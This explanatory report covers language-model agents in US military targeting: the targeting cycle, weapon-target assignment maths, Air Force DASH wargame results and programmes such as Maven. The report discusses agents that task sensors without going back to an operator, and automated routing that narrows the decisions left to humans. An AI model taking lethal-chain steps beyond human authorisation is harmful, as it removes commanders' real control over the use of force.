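# Language-model agents in military targeting: sensor tasking, drafted strike packages and the place of human decision

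## What are the steps of military targeting, and how does an agent differ from a chat assistant?

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack or otherwise act against, in what order and with what means. Staff officers do most of this work at desks. They study an enemy's fuel supply or air defences, pick out the parts that matter, match weapons to them, estimate the harm to civilians, seek a commander's approval and later assess what the strike achieved. Much of this is reading, writing and looking things up, work that language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to generate text in reply) can take on.

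In the simplest use, an analyst types a question and reads the answer, as with a consumer chatbot. A newer kind of system, the agent, connects a language model to databases, sensors and other software so that it can carry out several steps towards a goal without a new instruction for each. The ethicist Davidovic (2026) writes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that developers are already building, testing or selling such agents to combine battlefield data and manage battles.

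### The six phases of the targeting cycle

US forces follow a written procedure called the joint targeting cycle, where "joint" means that it covers all the services. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is an openly available version. Some details may have changed since then, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) limit web access to current joint publications to holders of a military access card. Commanders must follow the procedure unless exceptional circumstances require otherwise. Staffs often run several of its phases at once.

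The cycle starts with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the forces in an operation. The commander sets the objectives and states the commander's intent, a short account of the operation's purpose and intended end state. Targeting guidance based on these specifies which targets come first, how staff should identify them, what actions they may take, and who may approve a target in the commander's place. The plans staff writes the long-range guidance, and the operations staff issues the daily guidance.

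Intelligence officers do most of the work in the second phase, target development. They start with a system, such as the enemy's fuel industry, and break it down into wells, pipelines, refineries and storage. They then assess how much the system depends on each part, how quickly the enemy could repair that part and how easily an attack could disable it. The governing principle in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* is that a target matters only if it enables enemy actions that stand in the way of the commander's objectives.

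Each candidate gets an electronic folder with the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. Two checks follow:

- In vetting, national intelligence agencies look again at whether the object really is what the analysts think it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make this check optional and advise against applying it to every target, because doing so would overload the agencies and starve the risky cases of attention.
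- In validation, a board confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how troops may use force).

Targets that pass review go onto a target list, or onto a restricted list if limits apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies belong on a separate no-strike list, which the intelligence staff maintains. The commanders of the air, land and sea components then nominate targets for the coming period, and staff rank the nominations in a single draft list.

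The next step is capabilities analysis. Weaponeers, the specialists who calculate how many of which weapon would produce a given effect, identify a target's weak points and match each to a weapon or other means. They then rule out the pairings that cannot work and estimate the effects of the rest. A pairing can fail for legal reasons as well as physical ones, as when a bomb could destroy a building but US forces have no authority to strike in that country. Trained and certified staff also carry out collateral damage estimation, the set procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that all these estimates hold only for the conditions used to calculate them, that fairly small changes can invalidate them, and that a casualty estimate alone cannot determine whether a strike goes ahead.

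In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or changes the draft list after operations and intelligence officers brief the plan. By then, the targeting staff have condensed long folders into summaries of the target data, the weapon options, the collateral damage estimate and the probability that the weapon will reach the target. The staff judge advocate, a military lawyer, reviews whether the choice of targets and forces is legal, and civil affairs officers point out protected sites and risks to civilians. They advise, but the commander or a delegate decides, unless a strike is likely to exceed set limits on civilian harm. Those decisions go to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

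Commanders already approve summaries that other people prepared, but the traditional process includes people who can answer for those summaries. Planners explain their reasoning in the briefing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want the units that fly the missions to receive that reasoning and have a live link to the targeting staff, partly because the staff match weapons to targets using nominal performance figures and the units may have better ones.

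Those units do the detailed planning in the fifth phase and then carry out the mission. The U.S. Air Force makes them responsible for the accuracy of the data they receive, including impact coordinates, elevations and fuse settings. It asks them to check each item when the data cannot pass electronically between systems. Electronic transfer was therefore already replacing this human check before anyone proposed using a language model for the job.

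The sixth phase is assessment. Intelligence analysts estimate the damage, operations staff judge how the munitions performed, and together they look at unintended harm and recommend whether to attack again. Their findings inform the next round of guidance.

### Planned targets, targets of opportunity and the kill chain

Everything so far describes deliberate targeting, in which staff know of a target early enough to put it into a plan. Some of these targets have a scheduled time of attack, while others are "on call", with a plan ready for when they appear. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear or change too late to be included in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. Staff can plan ahead for most mobile targets, and a fixed target can become urgent, so the U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles.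 It gives the example of a bridge that planners mean to destroy at a set hour to trap an enemy force. If the enemy arrives early and is about to cross, the bridge needs an immediate decision.

Dynamic targeting keeps the same general standards of diligence, but staff have less time to meet them. They may know less about the target when they strike, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept if the intelligence meets operational and legal requirements. To reduce the time pressure, the Joint Chiefs advise settling as much as possible beforehand. Only the joint force commander may designate a "time-sensitive target", one important or dangerous enough to divert sensors and weapons from other work, and the commander must weigh the extra risk in doing so.

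For a single target, staff work through a shorter sequence, the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the first four terms come from a 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later.

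| Step | Who usually does it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Intelligence staff and the collection managers who assign sensors | Whether a detection is a possible target, a protected object, something to discard or something to keep watching |
| Fix | Analysts and sensor operators | Whether its identity is confirmed and its location exact enough for a weapon |
| Track | Sensor operators and collection managers | Which sensor keeps watch, and how long the chance to strike will last |
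| Target | Operations staff, weaponeers and lawyers, with a commander or delegate | Whether the strike is lawful and within guidance, which weapon to use, and whether to approve it |
| Engage | The unit that carries out the strike | Whether anything has changed that should stop it |
| Assess | Intelligence analysts | Whether the weapon hit, and whether to recommend another attack |

If the sensors lose a vehicle, staff have to return to earlier steps, fixing its position again and perhaps finding it again. The kill chain can also be compressed without AI. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that one aircraft with both sensors and weapons may complete the first five steps alone, with a much shorter approval process.

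The find, fix, track and assess steps mostly require sensor time, while the target and engage steps require labour and decisions. Automating find, fix and track is safer in the sense that nobody fires a weapon during those steps. But the person who approves a strike relies on an identification made at the fix step, and usually has no independent way to repeat it.

### How an agent works

A chat assistant takes a question and returns text. It takes no action of its own, and if the answer is incomplete, the user has to notice and ask again. An agent runs in a loop. Davidovic gives the example of a commander who says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks which. An agent might handle it like this:

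1. It receives the goal in ordinary words, together with whatever context its operators have supplied.
2. The language model generates a plan, for instance to collect recent footage of every truck and compare it with the description of the hostage.
3. Other software turns the next step of that plan into a tool call, a command to a database, a search program or a camera.
4. The result comes back into the model as new input. Three cameras may have picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing.
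5. The system stores what it has done and found, so that later steps can draw on it. This is the agent's memory.
6. The model compares the results with the goal. If they fall short it revises the plan and goes round again, perhaps sending a drone for a closer look. Otherwise it stops and reports the likeliest truck with reasons.

Words like "plan" describe the function of the text that the model generates. They don't imply that the software grasps what a hostage is.

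Older software could automate parts of this, but engineers had to anticipate the conditions. A program could raise an alarm when something crossed a perimeter because somebody had written that rule or trained a model for that purpose. A commander who began to care about a hostage halfway through an operation could not just tell the program to take that into account. Davidovic imagines a radar that reads a vehicle's speed as 45 mph while a camera tracker reads 38. Conventional software also needs a rule, tuned to that pair of sensors, to match the two readings to one vehicle. A language model could use the context to infer that different delays and viewing angles explain the gap.

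These cases are hypothetical, and Davidovic says it is unclear how far such uses have got in practice. She bases her model of a battle-management system on Lattice, a product of the defence company Anduril that links sensors and weapons in one display, but she finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. Her reasons for thinking agents better suited to the work are plausible, but they come largely from how the systems are built. A model that infers whether two readings belong to one vehicle can be wrong and merge two vehicles into one.

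The sixth step matters most for what follows, because the agent that gathered the evidence also tests whether there is enough of it, unless its designers have made it stop for a person to decide. In a chat, a person makes that decision.

### Language models and the other software around them

News reports tend to call all of this "AI", which makes it hard to tell what a language model contributed. The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for AI-assisted intelligence, targeting and command. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes at least three kinds of software in the system. Computer-vision models find and label objects in satellite and drone imagery, and each possible target appears on the user's screen in a yellow box. A recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets that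 could strike a chosen target, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Language models let analysts ask questions in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and develop courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out a mission.

A vision model may label a bus as a missile launcher. A ranking algorithm may work as designed but use an outdated fuel figure. A language model may write a fluent sentence that no record supports, or repeat the vision model's mistake in prose that makes it sound more certain. When a report claims that AI "picked" a target, the "AI" could be any of these systems or a plain database filter.

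CSIS cites an unnamed intelligence official, interviewed for a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, who credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence for the size of either gain, but it suggests that even enthusiasts of the programme attribute only part of the speedup to language models.

### Five degrees of delegation

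"Using a language model for targeting" can mean very different amounts of delegation. Take a mobile missile launcher that an analyst is following.

1. **Answering.** The analyst pastes in three reports on the launcher and asks for a summary. The model returns text and nothing else happens.
2. **Querying databases.** The analyst asks which launchers moved overnight. The software writes the searches, runs them and reports the results, so the analyst no longer chooses which records to open.
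3. **Drafting.** An officer asks for ways to destroy the launcher, and the software returns three options, each with an aircraft, a weapon and a route.
4. **Tasking.** Cloud hides the launcher, and the software orders a drone to fly lower and look again. A tasking is an order that sends a sensor, drone or unit to do something, so here the output moves equipment in the real world.
5. **Routing for approval.** The software assembles the target package, the file that goes to the person who approves the strike, sends it to the lawyer and then to the commander, and forwards the signed order to the unit.

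Real products can fit several of these categories. CSIS describes a 2023 demonstration by Palantir, the company that builds Maven, in which an analyst asks an assistant about battlefield conditions, receives proposed courses of action and then moves parts of the plan forward from the same window. The demonstration covered answering, querying and drafting, and came close to routing, but it showed planned features in an invented scenario. Davidovic stresses tasking, in which an agent with too little data on a possible target can direct another sensor at it without going back to the operator.

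The list is ordered roughly by how much happens without a person, from least to most, and not by how much harm an error can do. A wrong answer about whether a building is a school may do far more harm than a wasted drone flight. Errors in routing can also be serious, because whoever controls routing controls which doubts reach the commander and how many minutes are left to consider them.

### Decision points and meaningful human control

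A signature on a strike order shows that a person took part. Whether that person decided anything is a separate matter, and the idea of a decision point helps to separate the two. A decision point is a step at which someone can still change the outcome and has the information and the time to do so. It has to pass three tests:

- Information: does the person know enough, including what is doubtful or missing, to have a reason to choose differently?
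- Time: is there long enough to take that information in and act on it?
- Power: if the person says no, or asks for another look, does the outcome change?

The commander's review of the draft target list easily passes the test of power, since the commander may approve, reject or amend it. Whether it passes the test of information depends on how much of the doubt in the target folders was kept in the summaries. A pilot can call off an attack but may know little about why the target is on the list, and may have only seconds to decide. An analyst who learns from damage photographs that the supposed launcher was a bus has good information and plenty of time, but no power over that strike. Some decision points involve no formal approval. A sensor operator who feels unsure at the fix step and asks for a second pass is making a decision, and an agent that handles that step may remove this decision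 point without anyone having decided to remove a human from the chain.

Meaningful human control is the broader standard that people, not machines, must substantively determine the use of force, though its exact content is disputed. Diplomats and officials have discussed it mainly in the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations arms treaty, and in REAIM, a separate series of international meetings on responsible military AI. Davidovic uses a related phrase, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", for the requirement she finds central to both. She notes that both call for human judgment before or when forces deploy a weapon system. That leaves open what the human has to control. A narrow reading requires only that an informed person approve each strike. A wider one also requires people to control the steps that produced the information for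 that approval, including the choice of where to point the sensors.

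## How did software pair weapons with targets before language models, and how good are its plans now?

Pairing weapons with targets, the job of weaponeers, was one of the first military decisions that researchers turned into a formula, and armies have used computers to recommend pairings since the 1970s. The US Air Force now tests tools that draft the rest of the plan too, including supporting aircraft, fuel and routes. Its published results are striking, but they measure something less precisely defined than the old formula does.

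### The weapon-target assignment problem

The economist Alan Manne set out the problem in *A Target-Assignment Problem* (1958). A commander has several weapons and several targets, and any weapon may miss. The aim is to assign the weapons so that whatever survives does as little harm as possible. In its usual form, the task is to choose the assignment that minimises

$$\sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1 - p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

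The symbols mean the following:

- $i$ numbers the weapons and $j$ numbers the targets.
- $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, meaning how much the planner's side loses if that target survives.
- $p_{ij}$ is the probability that weapon $i$ destroys target $j$.
- $x_{ij}$ is the decision. It is 1 if weapon $i$ goes to target $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and each weapon can go to one target at most.

The chance that weapon $i$ fails against target $j$ is $1 - p_{ij}$. The exponent makes a weapon count only where the plan sends it, because any number to the power 0 is 1. The product $\prod$ multiplies the failure chances of all the weapons sent at one target, which gives the chance that the target survives (assuming one miss doesn't make another more likely). Multiplying by $V_j$ gives the expected loss from that target, and the sum $\sum$ adds the losses over all targets.

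In missile defence, the targets are incoming missiles and their values are those of the places they threaten. Suppose that interceptor A stops missile 1 with probability 0.8 and missile 2 with probability 0.6, while interceptor B stops either with probability 0.5. Missile 1 is heading for a place valued at 10 and missile 2 for a place valued at 6. If the defender fires both interceptors, there are four possible plans:

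| Plan | Expected loss if the second place is worth 6 | Expected loss if it is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A on missile 1, B on missile 2 | 10 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.5 = **5** | 10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.5 = 17 |
| A on missile 2, B on missile 1 | 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.4 = 7.4 | 10 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.4 = 17 |
| Both on missile 1 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 6 = 7 | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 30 = 31 |
| Both on missile 2 | 10 + 6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 11.2 | 10 + 30 × 0.4 × 0.5 = **16** |

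With the original values, the best plan is to defend both places. If the second value rises to 30 and nothing else changes, the best plan is to send both interceptors at missile 2 and leave the first place undefended. The switch happens at a value of about 26.7, so someone who enters 27 instead of 26 has chosen to leave the first place undefended, perhaps without realising it. The probabilities also affect the choice. If A's chance against missile 1 were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the two plans would tie when the second value is 30.

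Four plans are easy to compare by hand, but 20 weapons and 20 targets allow 20 to the power of 20 plans, or roughly a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Even with that many weapons and targets, standard methods would find the best plan quickly if each target could receive only one weapon. The problem is hard because the value of sending a weapon at a target depends on which others are sent at it. In the second version of the example, B's shot at missile 2 reduces the expected loss by 15 if B is alone, but by only 6 if A is already assigned there. A program therefore can't score every pairing separately and add up the scores.

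Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case exactly in a practical amount of time. Practical software uses shortcuts, such as repeatedly assigning the next weapon to the target where it reduces the expected loss most. That shortcut finds the best plan in both versions of the missile example but can miss it in larger cases. Ahuja and colleagues reported in 2007 that they could solve cases with up to 80 weapons and 80 targets exactly, and come very close to the best answer on larger ones within seconds.

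Software can therefore pair weapons with targets quickly and nearly optimally without a language model, as long as the inputs are right. If the probabilities assume clear skies and cloud moves in, the program still optimizes for clear skies. The formula also has no term for whether a target is what the analysts think it is, or whether striking it is lawful. Planners can forbid a pairing by setting its $x_{ij}$ to zero, but someone must first recognize that it should be forbidden.

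### Artillery software and what people approved

From the late 1970s, the US Army fielded TACFIRE, a computer system for directing artillery. A forward observer entered a target's type and location into a portable device, which sent them by radio to a computer at the artillery battalion. The computer calculated how to aim the guns and could recommend which batteries should fire, which shells to use and how many shells to fire. A fire direction officer then accepted or changed the recommendation, one fire mission at a time, often with an observer who could see the target and correct the fire.

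Its successor, the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), arrived in the mid-1990s and made more use of guidance that commanders set in advance. Staff entered which kinds of target mattered most, which weapons to prefer against each kind and where fire was restricted. The software checked each request against that guidance, map boundaries and the condition of the guns, then recommended a unit or passed the request to another headquarters. Staff could also set which missions had to stop on an operator's screen and which could move on. A commander who ranked rocket launchers above supply trucks was in effect choosing the values $V_j$ before any requests arrived. People could still approve individual missions, but the settings now determined part of the decision.

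In 2020 the Army tested FIRESTORM at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona during its Project Convergence exercise. Other software picked out possible targets in satellite images, FIRESTORM recommended a weapon for each, and a person approved each pairing before anyone fired. Army officials said that the time from detecting a target to firing on it fell from about 20 minutes to about 20 seconds. These figures come from the Army's own demonstration on its own range, so they show how fast the connected software could run but are little evidence of how good the pairings would be in a war. Unlike with TACFIRE, the approver was reviewing the output of two programs, one that had found the target and one that had chosen the weapon.

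Ukrainian programmers developed GIS Arta after the fighting in the Donbas began in 2014, and it has been used in combat for years. It collects target locations from drones, observers and other sources and offers them to suitable artillery units nearby, which is why journalists often compare it to a ride-hailing app. In public accounts, a commander generally confirms the target and a gun crew carries out the mission, while the software speeds up the search for a unit that is in range and free to fire. The accounts are less clear about how often commanders reject the software's choice of unit.

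None of these systems needed a language model, and neither does the Maven Smart System's recommendation algorithm, which ranks aircraft for a target. They all choose from a list of known weapons, using fields that engineers defined in advance. Drafting a whole course of action is harder because the plan also needs tankers, jamming, reconnaissance and a coherent sequence.

### How the Air Force tests its planning tools

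The largest public body of evidence on such drafting comes from a US Air Force wargame series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions, and in each sprint companies write software for one of them. The three sprints in 2025 took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas, so private firms and allied officers could take part, but they had to work with simulated battles and substitute data.

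The Air Force's DASH-1 sprint, in April 2025, tested software for working out which actions are possible, permissible and desirable for something on the battlefield, from attacking it to resupplying it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) gives the official account of the design. Air battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft during a fight, first worked through a combat scenario with only their usual tools. They then worked through similar scenarios with prototypes that four companies and an Air Force team had built during the event. The Air Force said that decisions came seven times faster on average, and that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people alone and generated three times as many valid solutions. It also said the software's errors were on a par with human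 errors.

Some of the improvement may come from practice, because the unaided run came first. The developers could also fit their tools to the test. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, they repeatedly tried out their code in wargames resembling the baseline one, with comments from the operators. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how a tool would handle a kind of battle its developers hadn't seen. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a sevenfold change in speed, but they matter more for claims about accuracy, where a few percentage points can count.

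### DASH-2: thousands of pairings, some of them unworkable

In July 2025, DASH-2 tested the pairing decision itself, which the Air Force calls "match effectors". An effector is anything that can produce the desired effect, such as a bomber or a cyber unit. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) asked for software that works out which effectors are able and permitted to achieve an effect, ranks the matches, and gives the uncertainties, gaps and conflicts behind the ranking.

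In the exercise, an order appeared on the battle manager's screen, the tool returned a ranked list of available weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from the list. The options included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. One sergeant told DefenseScoop that he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems, and he thought the software helped because it could suggest options he wouldn't have thought of. The same lack of training would have made it hard for him to spot a bad suggestion about one of those systems.

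The best-known figures come from Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, who said human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted these figures to a 400-fold difference in the rate of output. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster, with 30 times as many solutions. Claude's times imply a 120-fold increase in speed, so the two officers were probably measuring different things. The software was clearly much faster on either account, but the exact multiple is uncertain.

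Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 per problem, far more than any battle manager could read. In practice people see the top of the list, so the quality of the ranking matters more than the total. According to Ohlund, the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the developing situation. The Air Force hasn't said how often the top-ranked option was a good one.

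General Claude acknowledged that some of the plans had subtle errors and wouldn't have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud and bad weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which was too short to build in every relevant factor and check, and he expected that a person would need to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

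General Claude described an omission. The weapon was real, but the software had left the weather out of the calculation, so the value of $p_{ij}$ in Manne's formula was far too high. The word "hallucination" in that headline is misleading here, because it usually means that a language model has invented something, such as an aircraft that doesn't exist. Conventional software makes this kind of mistake easily, and the plan looks normal to anyone who doesn't know that this weapon can't see through cloud.

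The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gave a more favorable account, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance." In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The 90% is a projection, and at the measured rate about 30% of recommendations were invalid. Accuracy similar to that of people doesn't contradict General Claude, because people under pressure make many mistakes too. But the comparison is hard to interpret without the human error rate, which the Air Force didn't give for DASH-2.

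### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The Air Force did give a human rate for DASH-3, in September 2025, when it asked for complete courses of action. Six companies and one military team built tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Ohlund gave the example of a bomber that could approach its target from several directions, each with different risks and different needs for refuelling, reconnaissance, cyber support and suppression of air defences. Other problems included rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship.

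Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that, according to the official results, people typically took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options passed. There are several reasons to be cautious about these figures, which would be remarkable if they came from equal conditions and a representative tool.

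The most basic problem is that the 97% is the score of the best of seven tools, while the 48% describes the people in general. Picking the best tool after the test inflates its score. If seven equally good tools each submitted 30 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being viable, the top score would average about 89% by luck alone. Luck of that size can't explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, and the winning tool probably was very good at this task. But a military buying such software needs to know how the typical tool did and how consistent the best one was over repeated trials. The Air Force released neither figure, nor did it release the score of the best human crew, which would have been a fairer comparison for the best tool.

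The human score is also low because the experiment differed from the staff's normal work. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers deliberately took participants outside their usual training, gave them an hour to solve problems involving several services, and kept them under stress. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* mentions one enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The experiment also used unclassified approximations instead of the real, classified performance data that participants were used to. A trained joint staff with familiar data might do much better than 48%.

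But wars do produce unfamiliar problems and tired staff, and the software had no staff college training either. People and tools received the same briefing material, around 20 pages covering the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance. People forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, but the best software didn't. I think the result is good evidence for the narrower claim that a well-prepared planning tool can beat hurried, inexperienced staff at applying a large body of new reference data.

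The company whose software scored 97% had first standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. The score therefore reflects a good deal of human work, which someone would have to keep doing in a war as weapons run out, bases close and the enemy changes its equipment.

It's also unclear whether DASH-3 fixed the sort of error that General Claude described. Ohlund said weather wasn't a primary focus. Henley reports that the simulation's limits kept weather from being fully integrated, so staff introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, gave weather more prominence in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, describing it as a problem for the crew to discuss and work around. Neither officer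 said whether a tool had to reject an infrared weapon because of cloud.

### Who judged the plans, and against what standard?

The 97% and 48% figures depend on someone's judgement of which plans were viable. Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans. The Air Force's article doesn't name the judges, explain the scoring or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The 711th Human Performance Wing, part of the Air Force's research laboratory, was a partner in the experiment and had collected the data on operators in DASH-2, which gives some reason to trust the measurements. But the same organisation wanted to develop the tools, assessed them and announced the results. An outside team would need the scenarios, the plans and the scoring rules to check the figures.

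Viability is also a lower standard than Manne's. All four plans in the missile-defence example are viable because the defender could carry them out, but with the original values, the worst has an expected loss more than twice that of the best. A tool could therefore score 100% for viability and still offer mediocre plans. A viable plan also need not be lawful or wise. The published results do not show that the judges tested for civilian harm or for whether the target was correctly identified.

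Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. In the official article, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant who was sceptical at first, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her account suggests that the useful comparison would be between staff who work alone and staff who correct a machine's draft, which the figures of 97% and 48% don't measure.

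### Did the tools use language models?

Some of the DASH-1 tools used language models, but the public evidence doesn't establish that the best one did. The Air Force specified the problem and the expected output and left the method to the companies, whose names it generally withheld. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes the tools as "agentic AI", in contrast to chatbots that wait for a prompt. That label describes how independently the software ran, but an agent in this loose sense could run on fixed rules or an optimisation program instead of a language model.

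The clearest evidence is a vendor's description of its own system, without an independent measure of how well it performed. According to Defense and Munitions' *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, Raft demonstrated a platform at a DASH event that combines AI agents with language models. It processed simulated radar, data-link, chat and voice feeds, identified threats and tasked friendly aircraft under human oversight.

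Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3, and he warned about language models that may not have been trained on military jargon. His warning suggests that at least some of the tools used language models, but it doesn't show which part of the work the models did. A language model might interpret the commander's written guidance, and a conventional optimiser might then do the pairing. In that case the speed would come largely from the optimiser, and the language model could still misread the guidance. The output rate in DASH-2 doesn't show that language models did the pairing either, since ordinary optimisation software can easily produce 100 solutions a minute. The 97% therefore can't be taken as a measure of how well language models plan strikes.

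### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force began to connect the separate functions in an experiment called MASH, for Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes three tools used in sequence. The first recommends what actions to take against a target, the second ranks the capabilities that could carry out each action, and the third adds the support that the best matches need. The tools in each run came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the output of one tool to the next.

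Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could complete five or six with the tool's help. This is encouraging about workload, but it is one participant's estimate. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still going on and that early trends showed a significant gain in speed. He didn't give a percentage of viable plans to compare with the 97%. Operators at MASH served as "expert evaluators" who looked for faults in the tools' logic and told the developers sitting behind them. This helps improve the software but isn't an independent test.

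The official account, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026), describes a further DASH in July 2026, in which tools again recommended actions against targets and generated courses of action. In some scenarios the rules of engagement changed during the exercise, a harder and more realistic test than a fixed list of permitted actions. The account reports real-time measurements of each trial but no viability rate. The organisers want to move tools that pass validation onto classified networks for operational use.

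Ohlund expects people's role to change as the tools take on more of this work. He told SIGNAL Media that a human "in the loop" takes part in creating the decision, while a human "on the loop" receives recommendations that the computer has sorted, prioritised and sequenced, and then makes some final decisions. Many writers on autonomous weapons instead use "on the loop" to mean a person who supervises a machine and can stop it. By Ohlund's definition, a TACFIRE officer who reworked a fire mission was in the loop, and a general who chooses from a prepared list of options is on it. Ohlund described the second arrangement when he discussed MASH. An air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, so the computer's job is to prepare the options for a commander who does.

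## What agent programmes has the US military built since 2024?

The DASH tools were prototypes for simulated battles. Since 2024 the Pentagon has also started several programmes to put agents, or tools for building them, into working headquarters, and US forces have used one of these platforms in a war. Officials have given numbers of users and of targets struck but have said much less about what an agent did at each step, so the last column of the table covers only the delegation that public accounts support.

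| Programme | Dates and status | Delegation to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | In use before 2024, with over 100,000 users by September 2026 | Answering, querying and some drafting |
| Thunderforge | Prototype contract in March 2025 for two regional headquarters | Drafting and testing plans |
| Agent Network | Named as a project in January 2026 and launched on 25 June | Querying without a user's prompt, and drafting options |
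| European Command's agent initiative | In development in May 2026 | Too little detail to tell |
| GenAI.mil | Agent-building tool added in March 2026 | Answering, querying and drafting, mostly for office work |

### Maven and its language-model tools

Maven grew out of a project that the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage with machine learning. According to CSIS, by 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. The first Maven Smart System contract, in May 2024, was worth $480 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, with its own line in the long-term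 budget.

Access has spread quickly since then. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that from 1 October 2026 the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised staff at every level of the commands its order covers. The Coast Guard is also pursuing Maven, according to *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These reports don't show how many people with accounts use the platform's language-model tools.

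Those tools run through a layer of Palantir software called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. CSIS reviewed unpublished company documentation that describes three of them. Maven Threads works with documents that a user uploads. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that have access to an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic lets staff build, test and release functions that run on a language model, without writing code.

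A person normally starts an exchange with an interactive assistant, whereas a Logic function could be part of a larger workflow and run automatically whenever new data arrives. For example, staff might build one that writes a paragraph for a target folder each time a new vehicle is detected. The officer who later read the paragraph might not know that a language model wrote it. This example is hypothetical because the documentation describes only what the tools can do, and there is no public list of what units have built with them.

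Palantir published some examples of its own in March 2026. In one, an outside AI system detected objects and an agent let Maven's users ask about them in ordinary language. In another, an agent took in detections from drone sensors and suggested next steps. These vendor illustrations show agents helping with queries and drafting, but they don't show an agent ordering a drone to move.

A documented feature for sharing intelligence with allies comes closer to routing. It tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and automatically sends out products that staff are allowed to release, and its policy library runs on a language model. But it routes intelligence products, and the documentation does not make clear whether the model helps decide what can be released or only looks up the rules.

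Maven covers much more of the kill chain than its language models do. A user can view a detected target, order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. No public account shows a language model starting or forwarding such an order. But because the platform already connects detection to the strike order, giving an agent a larger role may depend more on the permissions administrators set than on new engineering.

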